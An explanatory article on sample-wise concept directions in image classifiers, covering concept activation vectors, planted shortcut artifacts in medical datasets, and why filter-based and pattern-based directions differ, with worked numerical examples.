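# Sample-wise concept directions in neural networks and their use in scoring explanation methods

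## Activations, concepts and directions

A sample-wise concept direction is a reference vector for testing explanations of neural networks, mainly networks that classify images. These explanations rely on the claim that one direction in a network's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes from an image, represents something a person would recognise, such as stripes, a band-aid, or a date stamped across the corner of the picture. To check this claim for the date stamp, a researcher makes two versions of a photograph that differ only in the stamp, runs both through the network and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The difference serves as the true direction for that photograph, and the explanation method's direction should point the same way.

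Engineers can use such directions to try to correct faults in a network. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier has learned to react to band-aids because they appeared more often with one diagnosis than with others in its training photographs. An engineer who has the band-aid direction can measure this reaction and try to train it out of the network. If the direction is wrong, the engineer will measure and alter something else, possibly without noticing.

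### From a photograph to a point

An image classifier passes pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many small computing units called neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation. The network is a single function that can be split into two parts after any layer. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025), which scores explanation methods against sample-wise directions, calls the first part the feature extractor, written $a$, and the second part the head. For an image $x$, the feature extractor returns $a(x)$, a list of $m$ activations, one for each neuron in the last layer before the split. The head turns these activations into class scores, such as one for melanoma and one for each other kind of skin lesion the network can name. The head receives no other input, so the image affects the class scores only through $a(x)$.

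The list $a(x)$ is the activation vector. In a layer with only two neurons, it might be (3, 1), which can be drawn as a point three units across and one up. Real layers have far too many neurons to draw, but the arithmetic is the same. A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, outputs a grid of positions with perhaps several hundred numbers at each, and researchers often flatten the grid into one long list. A 7 by 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position gives a list of 25,088 numbers, so each photograph becomes a point in a space with 25,088 axes.

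### Concepts as directions

In this literature, a concept is any property that people can label as present in an image or absent from it, such as a texture, an object, a colour, a doctor's ruler at the edge of a picture, or even overall brightness. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, made the idea easy to use by letting a set of example images define the concept. To study stripes, for example, a researcher collects pictures of striped things. The concept does not have to be one of the network's classes or a label in its training data, and for some concepts 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. The drawback is that poorly chosen pictures give a poor definition.

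A concept direction is the direction in which the activation vector moves when someone adds the concept to the input. In the two-neuron layer from earlier, a photograph has the activation vector (3, 1), and the same photograph with a date stamp has (5, 2), so the stamp moves the vector by (2, 1). Adding the stamp to a second photograph moves its vector from (0, 4) to (4, 6), a change of (4, 2). This change is twice as large, but (2, 1) describes the direction of both.

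The best-known example comes from words rather than pictures. Language models also turn their inputs into vectors, and researchers noticed in 2013 that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if the same step led from any male word to its female counterpart. The pattern doesn't hold consistently. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one popular set of word vectors scored 75% on an early test of such analogies but below 30% on a larger one.

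### The linearity assumption

To speak of *the* direction of a concept is to assume that there is one. Written out, the assumption is that

$$a(x_{\text{with}}) \approx a(x_{\text{without}}) + s\,v$$

where $v$ is the same vector for every photograph and only the positive number $s$, the size of the step, may vary. Researchers know the general idea as the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, every concept that a network uses has a linear direction; in its weak form, some do.

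It is an assumption, and the people who rely on it do not always argue for it. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers using the phrase by December 2025, and they classified a large share of the work they surveyed as assuming linearity to justify a tool. Researchers have found concepts that do not fit it, which rules out the strong form. It is hard to see what would refute the weak form, because finding a direction for one concept in one network is little evidence about other concepts or networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, treats linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Lee and colleagues go further and argue that a claim of linearity is definite only once someone specifies the network, the layer, the definition of the concept and the data.

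The definition of a concept can greatly affect how well linear classifiers detect it. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers identified the colour of each piece, black or white, from the activations with 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers redefined the concept as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%, though the board and the network were the same. Someone who had tested only black and white could easily have concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

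"Linear" can also mean two things here. The weaker meaning is that a flat boundary separates the images with the concept from those without it. The stronger meaning is the equation above, in which adding the concept moves every image the same way. Suppose the date stamp moves one photograph from (0, 0) to (2, 1) and another from (0, 3) to (2, 0). A vertical line halfway between 0 and 2 separates stamped from unstamped photographs perfectly, but the first photograph moved by (2, 1) and the second by (2, −3), so no single direction describes both. Pahde and colleagues state that they keep the assumption of linear separability. Treating one vector as the concept direction for a whole set of images also requires the stronger assumption, at least approximately.

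### The concept activation vector

Kim and colleagues called their estimate of a concept direction a concept activation vector, or CAV. They posted the method in 2017 and published it in 2018, and nearly all later work on concept directions builds on it. The method uses the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24.

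To find a CAV for stripes, an analyst collects pictures with stripes and a second set of random pictures, then runs both sets through the feature extractor to get two clouds of points. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to tell the clouds apart. The classifier has a weight vector $v$, with one weight per neuron, and a number $b$. It classifies a picture $x$ as striped if the dot product $v \cdot a(x)$ plus $b$ is above zero. For example, with weights (3, 4) and $b = -10$, the point (3, 1) is classified as striped because 9 + 4 − 10 = 3, and the point (0, 1) is classified as not striped because 4 − 10 = −6.

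The boundary is the set of points where the total is zero. With two neurons it is a straight line, and with more it is a hyperplane, the flat equivalent in higher dimensions. The weight vector, which is the CAV, is normal to the boundary (at right angles to it) and points to the striped side. Kim and colleagues tested whether a small step along the CAV raises the score for a class such as zebra, and summarised the results in a number they called the TCAV score.

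Any training method that produces a flat boundary can be used, but different methods give different boundaries. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the original software defaults to a linear support vector machine, a classifier trained to leave a wide margin between the boundary and the nearest examples on either side. The resulting vector also depends on which random pictures the analyst sampled and on randomness in the training.

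### Comparing directions and ranking images

Cosine similarity, one of two measures used often in tests of CAVs, compares the directions of two vectors. It divides their dot product by the product of their lengths, so the result depends only on the angle between them. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, because 3² + 4² = 25, so their cosine similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, opposite vectors score −1, and vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), score 0. Doubling a vector does not change the score, which suits CAVs because the length of a classifier's weight vector depends on details of training and carries little information about the concept.

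In a space with thousands of axes, two directions picked at random are almost always close to perpendicular. With 25,088 axes, their cosine similarity is typically about 0.006 above or below zero. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore far larger than chance would produce, even though it corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees and would look weak in two dimensions.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a list of scores ranks one group above another. It can be read as the share of all possible pairs of one positive and one negative case in which the positive case has the higher score. Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *area under roc curve* illustrates this with heart patients. For a CAV, the score of an image is the dot product of its activation vector with the CAV.

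Suppose the CAV is (1, 1). Two images with the concept lie at (3, 2) and (1, 1), so they score 5 and 2. Two images without it lie at (2, 1) and (0, 1), so they score 3 and 1. There are four ways to pair an image with the concept and an image without it. The image with the concept scores higher in three of them, the exception being the pair with scores 2 and 3, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random ranking has 0.5 on average. The AUC is the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the cut-off score varies, and this area equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

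### A CAV always comes out

A CAV can be computed for any set of images, whether or not they share a concept. Kim and colleagues noted that even a randomly chosen set produces a vector. Switching to a method without a classifier doesn't prevent this. *FastCAV* (2025) presents a method that takes the vector from the mean of all the activation vectors to the mean for the concept images, which can be calculated for any set of images.

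Even when a concept is meaningless, a classifier can usually separate its training images perfectly, because the activations have far more dimensions than there are images. A straight line can separate three dots on a sheet of paper however they are labelled "with" and "without", as long as the dots are not all in a row. In a space with 25,088 axes, a flat boundary can likewise separate any 100 points, barring unlikely coincidences in their positions. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained classifiers for 148 concepts on a standard image network, using 50 images with each concept and 50 without. All 148 classifiers separated their training images perfectly.

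Accuracy on images kept out of training is a better test, and Kim and colleagues used it to estimate at which layer a network learns a concept. Colours were easy to detect in every layer, while objects and people became easier to detect towards the output, which agrees with what others had found about such networks. But held-out accuracy shows only that something in the activations correlates with the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues demonstrated this by training a second set of classifiers on the mistakes of the first. For horses, they collected horseless images that the original classifier had marked as horses, and used these as the new classifier's "horse" examples, with no pictures of horses. Averaged over all the concepts, the new classifiers still reached 74% accuracy on held-out images, against 81% for the ordinary ones. The mean cosine similarity between the two kinds of CAV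 was 0.62, whereas the CAVs for sink and toilet, different objects often found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Much of what an ordinary CAV picks up therefore seems to be things that tend to appear with the concept.

As a safeguard, Kim and colleagues retrained each CAV many times, typically 500, against fresh batches of random images, and kept the concept only if its TCAV scores differed consistently from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a variant that trains 30 CAVs per concept and compares their scores with those of CAVs trained on pairs of random image sets. Both tests filter out noise well but are much weaker at catching a consistent mistake, because the concept images stay the same in every run. If most of the horse pictures contain grass, for example, every CAV trained on them may partly represent grass.

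A classifier can reach respectable accuracy even on the activations of a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) used film reviews to compare a trained language model with 100 copies whose weights were random. Linear classifiers detected positive or negative sentiment in every layer of the trained model well above chance, but in no layer was their accuracy statistically distinguishable from what the same method achieved on the random copies. The words of a review already indicate its sentiment, and random layers preserve enough of that information for a classifier to detect it. Photographs likewise contain stripes and date stamps in their pixels, so there is little reason to expect image networks to behave differently.

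All of these checks use the same labelled images that produced the CAV, or more images of the same kind. Detecting a CAV that is consistently wrong requires some independent knowledge of how an image's activations change when only the concept is added to the image.

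## Deriving a concept direction from a pair of images

Researchers get this knowledge by editing images themselves. If someone lays a date stamp over a photograph and changes nothing else, any change in the network's activations must come from the stamp. Pahde and colleagues build their definition on this. For image number $i$ they take a version with the concept, $x_i^{+}$, and a version without it, $x_i^{-}$, and define the sample-wise direction as

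$$h_i = a(x_i^{+}) - a(x_i^{-})$$

where $a$ is the feature extractor, the part of the network up to the chosen layer. They treat $h_i$ as the ground truth for image $i$ and judge a CAV by how closely it points the same way.

Their reason comes from how people use CAVs. The small step in the TCAV test is meant to stand for adding a little of the concept to the image. That substitution only makes sense if adding the vector to the activations has the same effect as adding the concept to the image. For $h_i$ and its own image, the two match exactly, because $a(x_i^{-}) + h_i = a(x_i^{+})$, so the head gives the same class scores either way.

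That equation would hold for any two images, though. For example, subtracting the activations of a cat photograph from those of a lorry photograph gives a vector that, when added to the cat activations, produces the lorry activations exactly. The vector $h_i$ is a concept direction only because the editing is assumed to change the concept and nothing else that affects the activations.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) had already used the same difference in *From Hope to Safety*. They wrote the edit as a function $\varphi$ that adds the concept to any image $x$, so the change in activations is $a(\varphi(x)) - a(x)$. When $\varphi$ is a short program, a researcher can make a pair from every image in a dataset with almost no effort and without labeling any.

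### From two images to one vector

Pahde and colleagues take networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and train them further on medical or synthetic images. Before this training, they add the concept to some images of a single class in the medical sets, so that the network can learn it as a shortcut. After training, they run both versions of an image through the network, record the activations at one layer and subtract one set from the other.

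Even a network trained without the planted shortcut would yield a vector, because a stamp changes pixels. But a network that has learned to rely on stamps probably responds to them more specifically, and that is also when an engineer would want the direction.

Each layer gives a different vector, usually with a different number of entries, so the "true direction" of a stamp is always specific to one layer. Pahde and colleagues expect colours and edges to appear in early layers and band-aids nearer the output. They compute sample-wise directions at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image network, and use the last of these layers for several further tests. Dreyer and colleagues used only the last convolutional layer, where they thought features were most likely to be cleanly separated.

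No single layer is obviously right for every concept. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) compared CAVs from different layers on several medical datasets. CAVs from layers near the output could pick out chest X-rays showing a pacemaker, but CAVs from earlier layers could not. When the researchers traced CAVs back to regions of the image, middle layers worked better for timestamps and earlier layers for a black circle imitating the view through a microscope. The best layer for finding images with a concept was sometimes not the best one for locating the concept within them.

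### Pooled or flattened activations

The 512 numbers at each grid position of a convolutional layer come from 512 filters, which are small pattern detectors. Flattening keeps every filter's output at every position. Pooling keeps one number per filter, either the average over the grid or the maximum. Dreyer and colleagues used the maximum:

$$a_k(x) = \max_{p}\; a_{k,p}(x)$$

where $k$ is the filter and $p$ runs over the positions. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* follows the same practice.

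The choice between flattening and max-pooling can change the concept direction a great deal. Suppose one filter responds to printed digits and the grid has only four positions. On a photograph without a stamp, the filter outputs (0, 1, 2, 0). A stamp at the last position changes this to (0, 1, 2, 5), and a stamp at the first position changes it to (5, 1, 2, 0). The flattened differences are (0, 0, 0, 5) and (5, 0, 0, 0), which are perpendicular even though the stamp is the same. With max-pooling, the filter's value rises from 2 to 5 in both cases, a difference of 3.

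Pooling can hide the change that the stamp causes. If a shop sign elsewhere in the photograph already makes the filter output 6, the maximum is 6 with or without the stamp, so the pooled difference is zero even though the activations under the stamp have changed. Pooling also weakens the argument for the definition. The head usually receives the whole grid, so we can't add a pooled vector to its input without first deciding how to spread the vector over the positions.

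Pahde and colleagues don't specify in *Navigating Neural Space* whether they pooled or flattened the activations. They identify the largest entries of their CAVs by filter number, without a grid position, which suggests that each filter has one entry and so that they pooled. This choice matters when comparing scores from different studies because it affects what counts as a high score. The cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about ±0.006 for the flattened layer and about ±0.04 after pooling to 512 entries.

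### Three pairs, three directions

Take a layer with two neurons and three photographs, each with and without a date stamp.

| Photograph | Activations without the stamp | Activations with the stamp | Sample-wise direction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (4, 2) | (3, 0) | 3 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (5, 5) | (3, 4) | 5 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | (4, 0) | (4, −3) | 5 |

The stamp raises the first neuron's activation by 3 or 4 every time, but the second neuron's activation stays the same in photograph 1, rises by 4 in photograph 2 and falls by 3 in photograph 3, so the directions differ. The vectors (3, 0) and (3, 4) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and (3, 0) and (4, −3) have one of 0.8. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are perpendicular, so someone who had only photographs 2 and 3 might think that the researcher had added two unrelated concepts.

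The direction is called sample-wise because each vector is exact for its own photograph but may be wrong for others. Adding the direction from photograph 1 to the activations of photograph 2 gives (2, 1) + (3, 0) = (5, 1), but the network's actual activations for the stamped photograph 2 are (5, 5).

No single CAV can match all three directions. Dreyer and colleagues also averaged the differences over all images to get one reference vector. In the example, the average is (10/3, 1/3), which is within 6 degrees of the direction for photograph 1 but more than 40 degrees from each of the other two. Averaging mostly cancels the erratic changes in the second neuron and leaves the part of the response that the photographs share.

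Real networks behave this way partly because their layers are nonlinear, so the effect of a stamp depends on what else is in the picture. The edit can also be stronger in some images than in others. Dreyer and colleagues found that a black timestamp on a dark background barely changed the image, and the directions from such images tended to agree poorly with the CAV.

### Stamps, brightness and hidden messages

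Pahde and colleagues planted shortcuts in two medical datasets. ISIC2019 contains 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes. They added a printed timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images and to none in the other classes, so a stamp predicted melanoma perfectly in training. A VGG16 network learned this shortcut, and its accuracy fell from 82% on clean test images to 28% when every test image had a stamp.

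The other dataset consists of 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, which doctors use to estimate bone age. Pahde and colleagues divided the ages into five groups and brightened 20% of the images in the middle group, 92 to 137 months (about 7.5 to 11.5 years). They chose brightness because it has no specific location in the image, so methods that explain a decision by marking a region cannot show it.

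These percentages, the bias rates, affect what the network learns during training but do not appear in the formula for $h_i$. The researchers can make pairs by stamping or brightening any number of clean images, including images from classes that never had the concept in training.

For the same X-rays, Dreyer and colleagues had given an exact rule for the brightening. It replaces each pixel value $v$, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), with

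$$0.7\,v + 0.3 \times 255$$

A black pixel rises from 0 to 76.5, a pixel at 200 rises only to 216.5, and a white one stays at 255. A bright X-ray therefore changes less than a dark one, which is another reason the sample-wise directions can differ. The rule also shrinks the difference between any two pixels by 30%, so the edited X-ray has less contrast as well as being brighter.

Dreyer and colleagues used two further edits. On ImageNet they stamped half of the images in one class, tench (a fish). To strengthen the shortcut, they also stamped 0.1% of images from all classes and changed their labels to "tench". On ISIC2019 they hid a text message in the lowest two or three bits of each pixel value, in 8% or 12.5% of melanoma images depending on the network. Changing the lowest three bits moves a value by at most 7 out of 255, which people can hardly see. The edit is precise and a network can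 learn it, though it may not be a human concept.

Such insertions also work outside images. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, researchers added static noise to the first second of one channel in electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to plant a shortcut for a network that reads them. Although they did not do this to compute sample-wise directions, the difference between a recording's activations with and without the noise would give one in the same way.

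### Real artifacts cut out and pasted in

A program can easily add a timestamp to an image, but the shortcuts that worry doctors are already in the photographs. ISIC2019 contains real band-aids, rulers and marks that dermatologists have drawn on the skin. No one has a second photograph of each lesion from the same angle without the band-aid, so Pahde and colleagues cut these objects and marks out of the images that contained them and pasted them onto clean test images. The sample-wise direction is the activation vector of the altered image minus that of the clean one.

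Cutting a band-aid out of an image requires a mask that shows which pixels belong to it, and drawing thousands of masks by hand would be slow. Pahde and colleagues describe an automatic method in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. It starts with a CAV for band-aids. Layer-wise relevance propagation then works backwards through the network and assigns each pixel a share of the image's score on that CAV. This produces a heatmap, and the pixels above a cut-off value form the mask.

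For real artifacts, the ground-truth pair depends partly on an earlier CAV. If that CAV also captures the skin around band-aids, the cut-out will include some of that skin. In an earlier version of *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues called evaluation with these estimated masks error-prone. Such problems can be hard to avoid with natural concepts, as in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs from which networks learn to associate shirt collars with non-blonde hair. Dreyer and colleagues computed CAVs for the collar but checked alignment only for the concepts they had inserted themselves.

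Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, used a softer version of cutting and pasting, mainly for reflections, the white spots that a bright lamp leaves on a skin photograph. In ISIC2019 these occur mostly with one benign diagnosis. Instead of a mask with hard edges, they used the heatmap itself as a set of weights $w$ between 0 and 1 and blended the two photographs pixel by pixel:

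$$w \times \text{reflection image} + (1 - w) \times \text{clean image}$$

Where the weight is 0.8, for example, a reflection pixel of 250 and a clean pixel of 100 combine to 0.8 × 250 + 0.2 × 100 = 220. Where the weight is zero, the clean photograph is unchanged. This suits reflections, which fade out gradually and have no outline to cut along. The heatmaps again came from CAVs, and the researchers checked them by hand and discarded those that highlighted unrelated parts of the image. They then pasted reflections onto 1,000 clean images from the class in which reflections usually occur, and did the same for band-aids and skin marks, using the class in which each usually occurs.

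### Synthetic birds

An image is easier to edit when a computer draws all of it. FunnyBirds is a program that renders cartoon-like birds in simple three-dimensional scenes. It has 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 wings, which combine into 2,592 different birds. Because the program builds each scene from a list of parts and objects, a researcher can change one entry and render the scene again with the same camera position, lighting and background.

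Bareeva and colleagues used it to add an object. They created two classes of birds with 5,000 images each, then put a green box into 33% of the training images of class 0 and relabeled those images as class 1. The network learned to predict class 1 when the box was present, whatever the bird looked like. For the pairs, they rendered 1,000 birds of class 0 without the box and 1,000 with it, always placing the box at the same position relative to the bird. The researchers point out that the box hides much of the beak in some images, so the difference in activations also reflects the missing beak.

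They also built a harder set with ten classes and ten different background objects. Half of the class 0 images contained between one and ten of these objects, chosen at random, and no other class had any. A network might have identified class 0 by counting objects, so the researchers added other objects to the remaining images until the totals were spread equally. They then rendered 1,000 images with each of the ten objects, which gave a separate set of directions for each object.

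Pahde and colleagues instead defined ten FunnyBirds classes, each by exactly one part. Classes 1 to 4 each have a different shape of yellow beak, and classes 5 to 10 each have a different combination of wing shape (one of two) and wing colour (red, green or blue). All other parts vary at random from bird to bird, so a network can recognise a class reliably only by its defining part. There is no bias rate, because every bird has the part that defines its class. The training data contained 500 images per class and the test data 100.

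The two images in a pair show the same bird, with only its defining part replaced by another chosen at random. In the paper's example, a yellow beak of shape 1 becomes a yellow beak of shape 3.

### Adding a concept and replacing it

When the concept is a timestamp, the "without" image has no stamp, so $h_i$ describes the effect of a stamp compared with none. In FunnyBirds, $h_i$ instead describes the effect of having one beak rather than another, because the "without" image has a different beak.

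A good reason to swap the beak rather than remove it is that every bird in the training data has one. A bird without a beak would be unlike any training image, so the network's activations might change for that reason alone. A bird with a different beak is ordinary, and in the example above it belongs to class 3, which is defined by beak shape 3. But the vector then points away from class 3 as much as towards class 1.

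A small calculation shows how much can depend on the replacement. Suppose that a bird without a beak would have the activations (1, 1), and that beak 1 adds (3, 1), beak 2 adds (3, −1) and beak 3 adds (1, 3). The direction for adding beak 1 is simply (3, 1). If beak 1 replaces beak 3, the direction is

$$(3, 1) - (1, 3) = (2, -2)$$

and if it replaces beak 2, the direction is

$$(3, 1) - (3, -1) = (0, 2)$$

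The first neuron responds equally to beaks 1 and 2, so it contributes nothing to the difference when one replaces the other. More generally, the difference excludes whatever the two beaks have in common. If both are yellow, $h_i$ will contain little or nothing about yellow, although Pahde and colleagues define the concept as a part with both a particular shape and a particular colour.

The vectors (2, −2) and (0, 2) point in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.71), yet both are correct sample-wise directions for beak 1. Because Pahde and colleagues chose the replacement at random for each image, their FunnyBirds directions would vary somewhat even if every beak had the same effect on every bird.

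The X-rays are an intermediate case. An image always has some brightness, so brightening it replaces one level with a higher one, and the vector represents "brighter than this X-ray was before". Even the timestamp replaces the skin beneath it, which matters little when it covers blank skin at the edge of the photograph but more when it covers part of the lesion.

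## Why the direction that best separates images can differ from the concept direction

Pahde and colleagues score two families of CAV against the sample-wise directions. Both use the activation vectors of a set of images and a yes/no concept label for each image. A filter-CAV comes from predicting the labels from the activations, and a pattern-CAV comes from predicting the activations from the labels. The two vectors point the same way in some simple cases, but not in general. A filter-CAV can be far from the concept direction even when it separates the images better than any other vector.

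### Two regressions in opposite directions

Let $A$ be a table of activations with one row per image and one column per neuron, $t$ the column of concept labels, and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones. Ridge regression, one standard way to compute a filter-CAV, solves

$$\min_{h,\,b}\ \lVert t - Ah - \mathbf{1}b\rVert_2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_2$$

The product $Ah$ contains the dot product of each activation vector with $h$. The first term measures how far these scores, shifted by the number $b$, are from the labels. The second term penalizes large weights, with strength $\lambda$. Support vector machines and logistic regression measure the error differently, but they also find the combination of neurons that best recovers the label.

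The pattern-CAV solves

$$\min_{h,\,b}\ \lVert A - t\,h^{\top} - \mathbf{1}b^{\top}\rVert_F$$

Here $b$ contains a baseline for each neuron, and the subscript $F$ means that the squared errors in all cells of the table count equally. Each neuron has its own column and its own entry in $h$, so the problem splits into a separate regression for each neuron. Neuron $k$'s entry is the slope of the line that best predicts its activation from the label. This slope doesn't depend on the other neurons' activations, whereas every weight in a filter-CAV does.

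For yes/no labels, the slope has a simple form. The slope of a regression line is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the predictor. Let the labels be 1 and 0, let $p$ be the share of images with the concept, and let $m_k^{+}$ and $m_k^{-}$ be neuron $k$'s average activation with and without it. The variance of the labels is $p(1-p)$. The covariance is

$$p\,m_k^{+} - p\left(p\,m_k^{+} + (1-p)\,m_k^{-}\right) = p(1-p)\left(m_k^{+} - m_k^{-}\right)$$

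Dividing by the variance leaves $h_k = m_k^{+} - m_k^{-}$, so the pattern-CAV is the difference of the two group means. Labels of +1 and −1 would halve its length but not change its direction. In the earlier AUC example, the images with the concept were at (3, 2) and (1, 1) and those without it at (2, 1) and (0, 1). The group means are (2, 1.5) and (1, 1), so the pattern-CAV is (1, 0.5).

If the images with the concept are edited copies of the images without it, the difference of means is exactly the average of the sample-wise directions. For instance, the three photographs with and without a date stamp have group means of (13/3, 7/3) and (1, 2), which differ by the same (10/3, 1/3) as before. Usually the two groups contain different photographs, so the difference of means also includes anything else that distinguishes them on average. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues,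 2025) warns that researchers have largely overlooked how much a CAV can depend on the rather arbitrary choice of images without the concept.

Schnoor and colleagues also show that some methods give the same or nearly the same direction. FastCAV, which takes the vector from the overall mean to the concept mean, has the same direction as the pattern-CAV whatever the group sizes, and is exactly half as long when the groups are equally large. Ridge regression gives nearly the same direction too if its penalty $\lambda$ is large enough, because the penalty then outweighs the information about how neurons vary together. An analyst who increases $\lambda$ therefore moves a filter-CAV towards the pattern-CAV, perhaps without intending to.

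### Heartbeats in brain recordings

The distinction comes from brain imaging. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal $s$ plus a strong heartbeat $d$, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first gives $(s + d) - d = s$, so the best filter is (1, −1). The two weights are equally large, even though the second channel contains no brain signal. The pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that the signal is only in the first channel.

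The heartbeat is a distractor, meaning variation in the data that is unrelated to the label. In a network's activations, distractors include random noise and also other concepts, such as hair or skin tone when the label is about band-aids. A filter has to both amplify the signal and suppress the distractors, and its weights reflect both. Haufe and colleagues point out that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

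In a second example, the weight on the irrelevant channel is even larger than the weight on the relevant one. Two groups of measurements have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so their means differ only in the first channel. But the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, and the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). Its output correlates with the label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

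Haufe and colleagues derived a formula that turns a filter $w$ into its pattern:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x\,w}{\sigma_{\hat s}^2}$$

$\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of channels varies together, and $\sigma_{\hat s}^2$ is the variance of the filter's output. The variance is a single number, so it affects only the length. In the example, with groups of equal size,

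$$\begin{pmatrix} 3.27 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which points along the first channel, as it should. Filter and pattern coincide if the channels are uncorrelated and equally variable, because multiplying by the covariance matrix then changes only the length of $w$. Brain recordings almost never meet that condition.

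They tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, one distractor 60% and other noise 30%. The weights of a logistic classifier without a penalty correlated at only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalties raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the type. Converting the weights raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. Computing each channel's covariance with the label worked as well as converting the weights. Correlation with the label did worse (0.87), because it divides by each channel's total variability and so gives too little weight to channels where the signal overlaps with the distractor.

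The difference also appears in real recordings, where physics provides a partial check. Haufe and colleagues extracted five components from the scalp recordings of a resting subject and tested how well activity at a single point in the brain could explain each component's pattern and filter. The correlations were 0.96 to 0.98 for the patterns and 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters.

### From brains to image networks

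Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, applied the argument to image networks. In their toy example, the signal lies along (1, 0) and a single distractor along (1, 1), so the best filter is (1, −1), at right angles to the distractor. The filter has to rotate when the distractor does, but if only the signal rotates, the filter changes only in length or sign. The filter's direction therefore depends mostly on the distractor, and we can't determine the signal's direction from the weights alone.

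If the noise is equally strong in every direction, tilting the filter can't cancel any of it, so the shortest weight vector that separates the images points along the signal. How far a filter-CAV differs from the concept direction therefore depends on how structured the distractors in a real layer are.

Kindermans and colleagues looked for structured distractors in VGG16, the image network that Pahde and colleagues later used. For each neuron, they removed the part of its input that lay along a candidate direction and measured how well a linear regression could still predict the neuron's output from the rest. In the higher layers, using the neuron's own weight vector as the direction removed little more information than using a random direction, while using a direction computed from covariances removed much more. The experiment tested the network's own weights rather than CAVs, but the result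 suggests that structured distractors are common in image networks.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the weights and the converted patterns of 150 linear classifiers, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two language models. The median cosine similarity between the weights and the converted pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The converted pattern and the difference of means were almost identical (0.99). The weights were also less stable. Among five versions of a classifier trained on different parts of the data, the two least similar weight vectors typically had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the patterns. These results don't prove that the patterns were right, because a stable estimate can still be inaccurate, but vectors as different as the weights and the patterns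 can't both be good estimates of one direction.

### Rotated noise, worked through

Pahde and colleagues build a two-neuron example in which the true concept direction is known. The concept adds (1, 0) to the activations. Each neuron has its own noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and a shared noise term with variance 1 affects both neurons along the direction $(\sin\tau, \cos\tau)$. Changing the angle $\tau$ rotates the shared noise.

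Consider filters of the form $(1, w_2)$. The average score of images with the concept exceeds that of images without it by 1, whatever $w_2$ is, because the concept doesn't affect the second neuron. The choice of $w_2$ changes only how much the scores spread around those averages. Their variance is

$$\sigma^2\,(1 + w_2^2) + (\sin\tau + w_2\cos\tau)^2$$

Differentiating with respect to $w_2$ and setting the result to zero gives

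$$w_2 = -\frac{\sin\tau\,\cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}$$

For $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and $\tau = 45°$, the filter's second component is −0.5 / 0.6 = −0.83. The filter (1, −0.83) is about 40 degrees from the concept direction (cosine similarity 0.77).

This tilt improves classification. The second neuron contains no information about the concept, but it shares noise with the first. Subtracting 0.83 times the second neuron's activation removes most of that noise, just as subtracting the second channel removed the heartbeat. The variance of the scores falls from 0.60 to 0.18. With a cut-off halfway between the two averages, accuracy rises from 74% for a filter that points exactly along the concept to 88% for the tilted filter.

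The tilt depends on the angle of the noise, as these values for $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ show:

| Noise angle $\tau$ | $w_2$ | Cosine of filter with concept direction | AUC along concept direction | AUC along filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 30° | −0.51 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 45° | −0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 60° | −1.24 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 75° | −1.50 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
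| 90° | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

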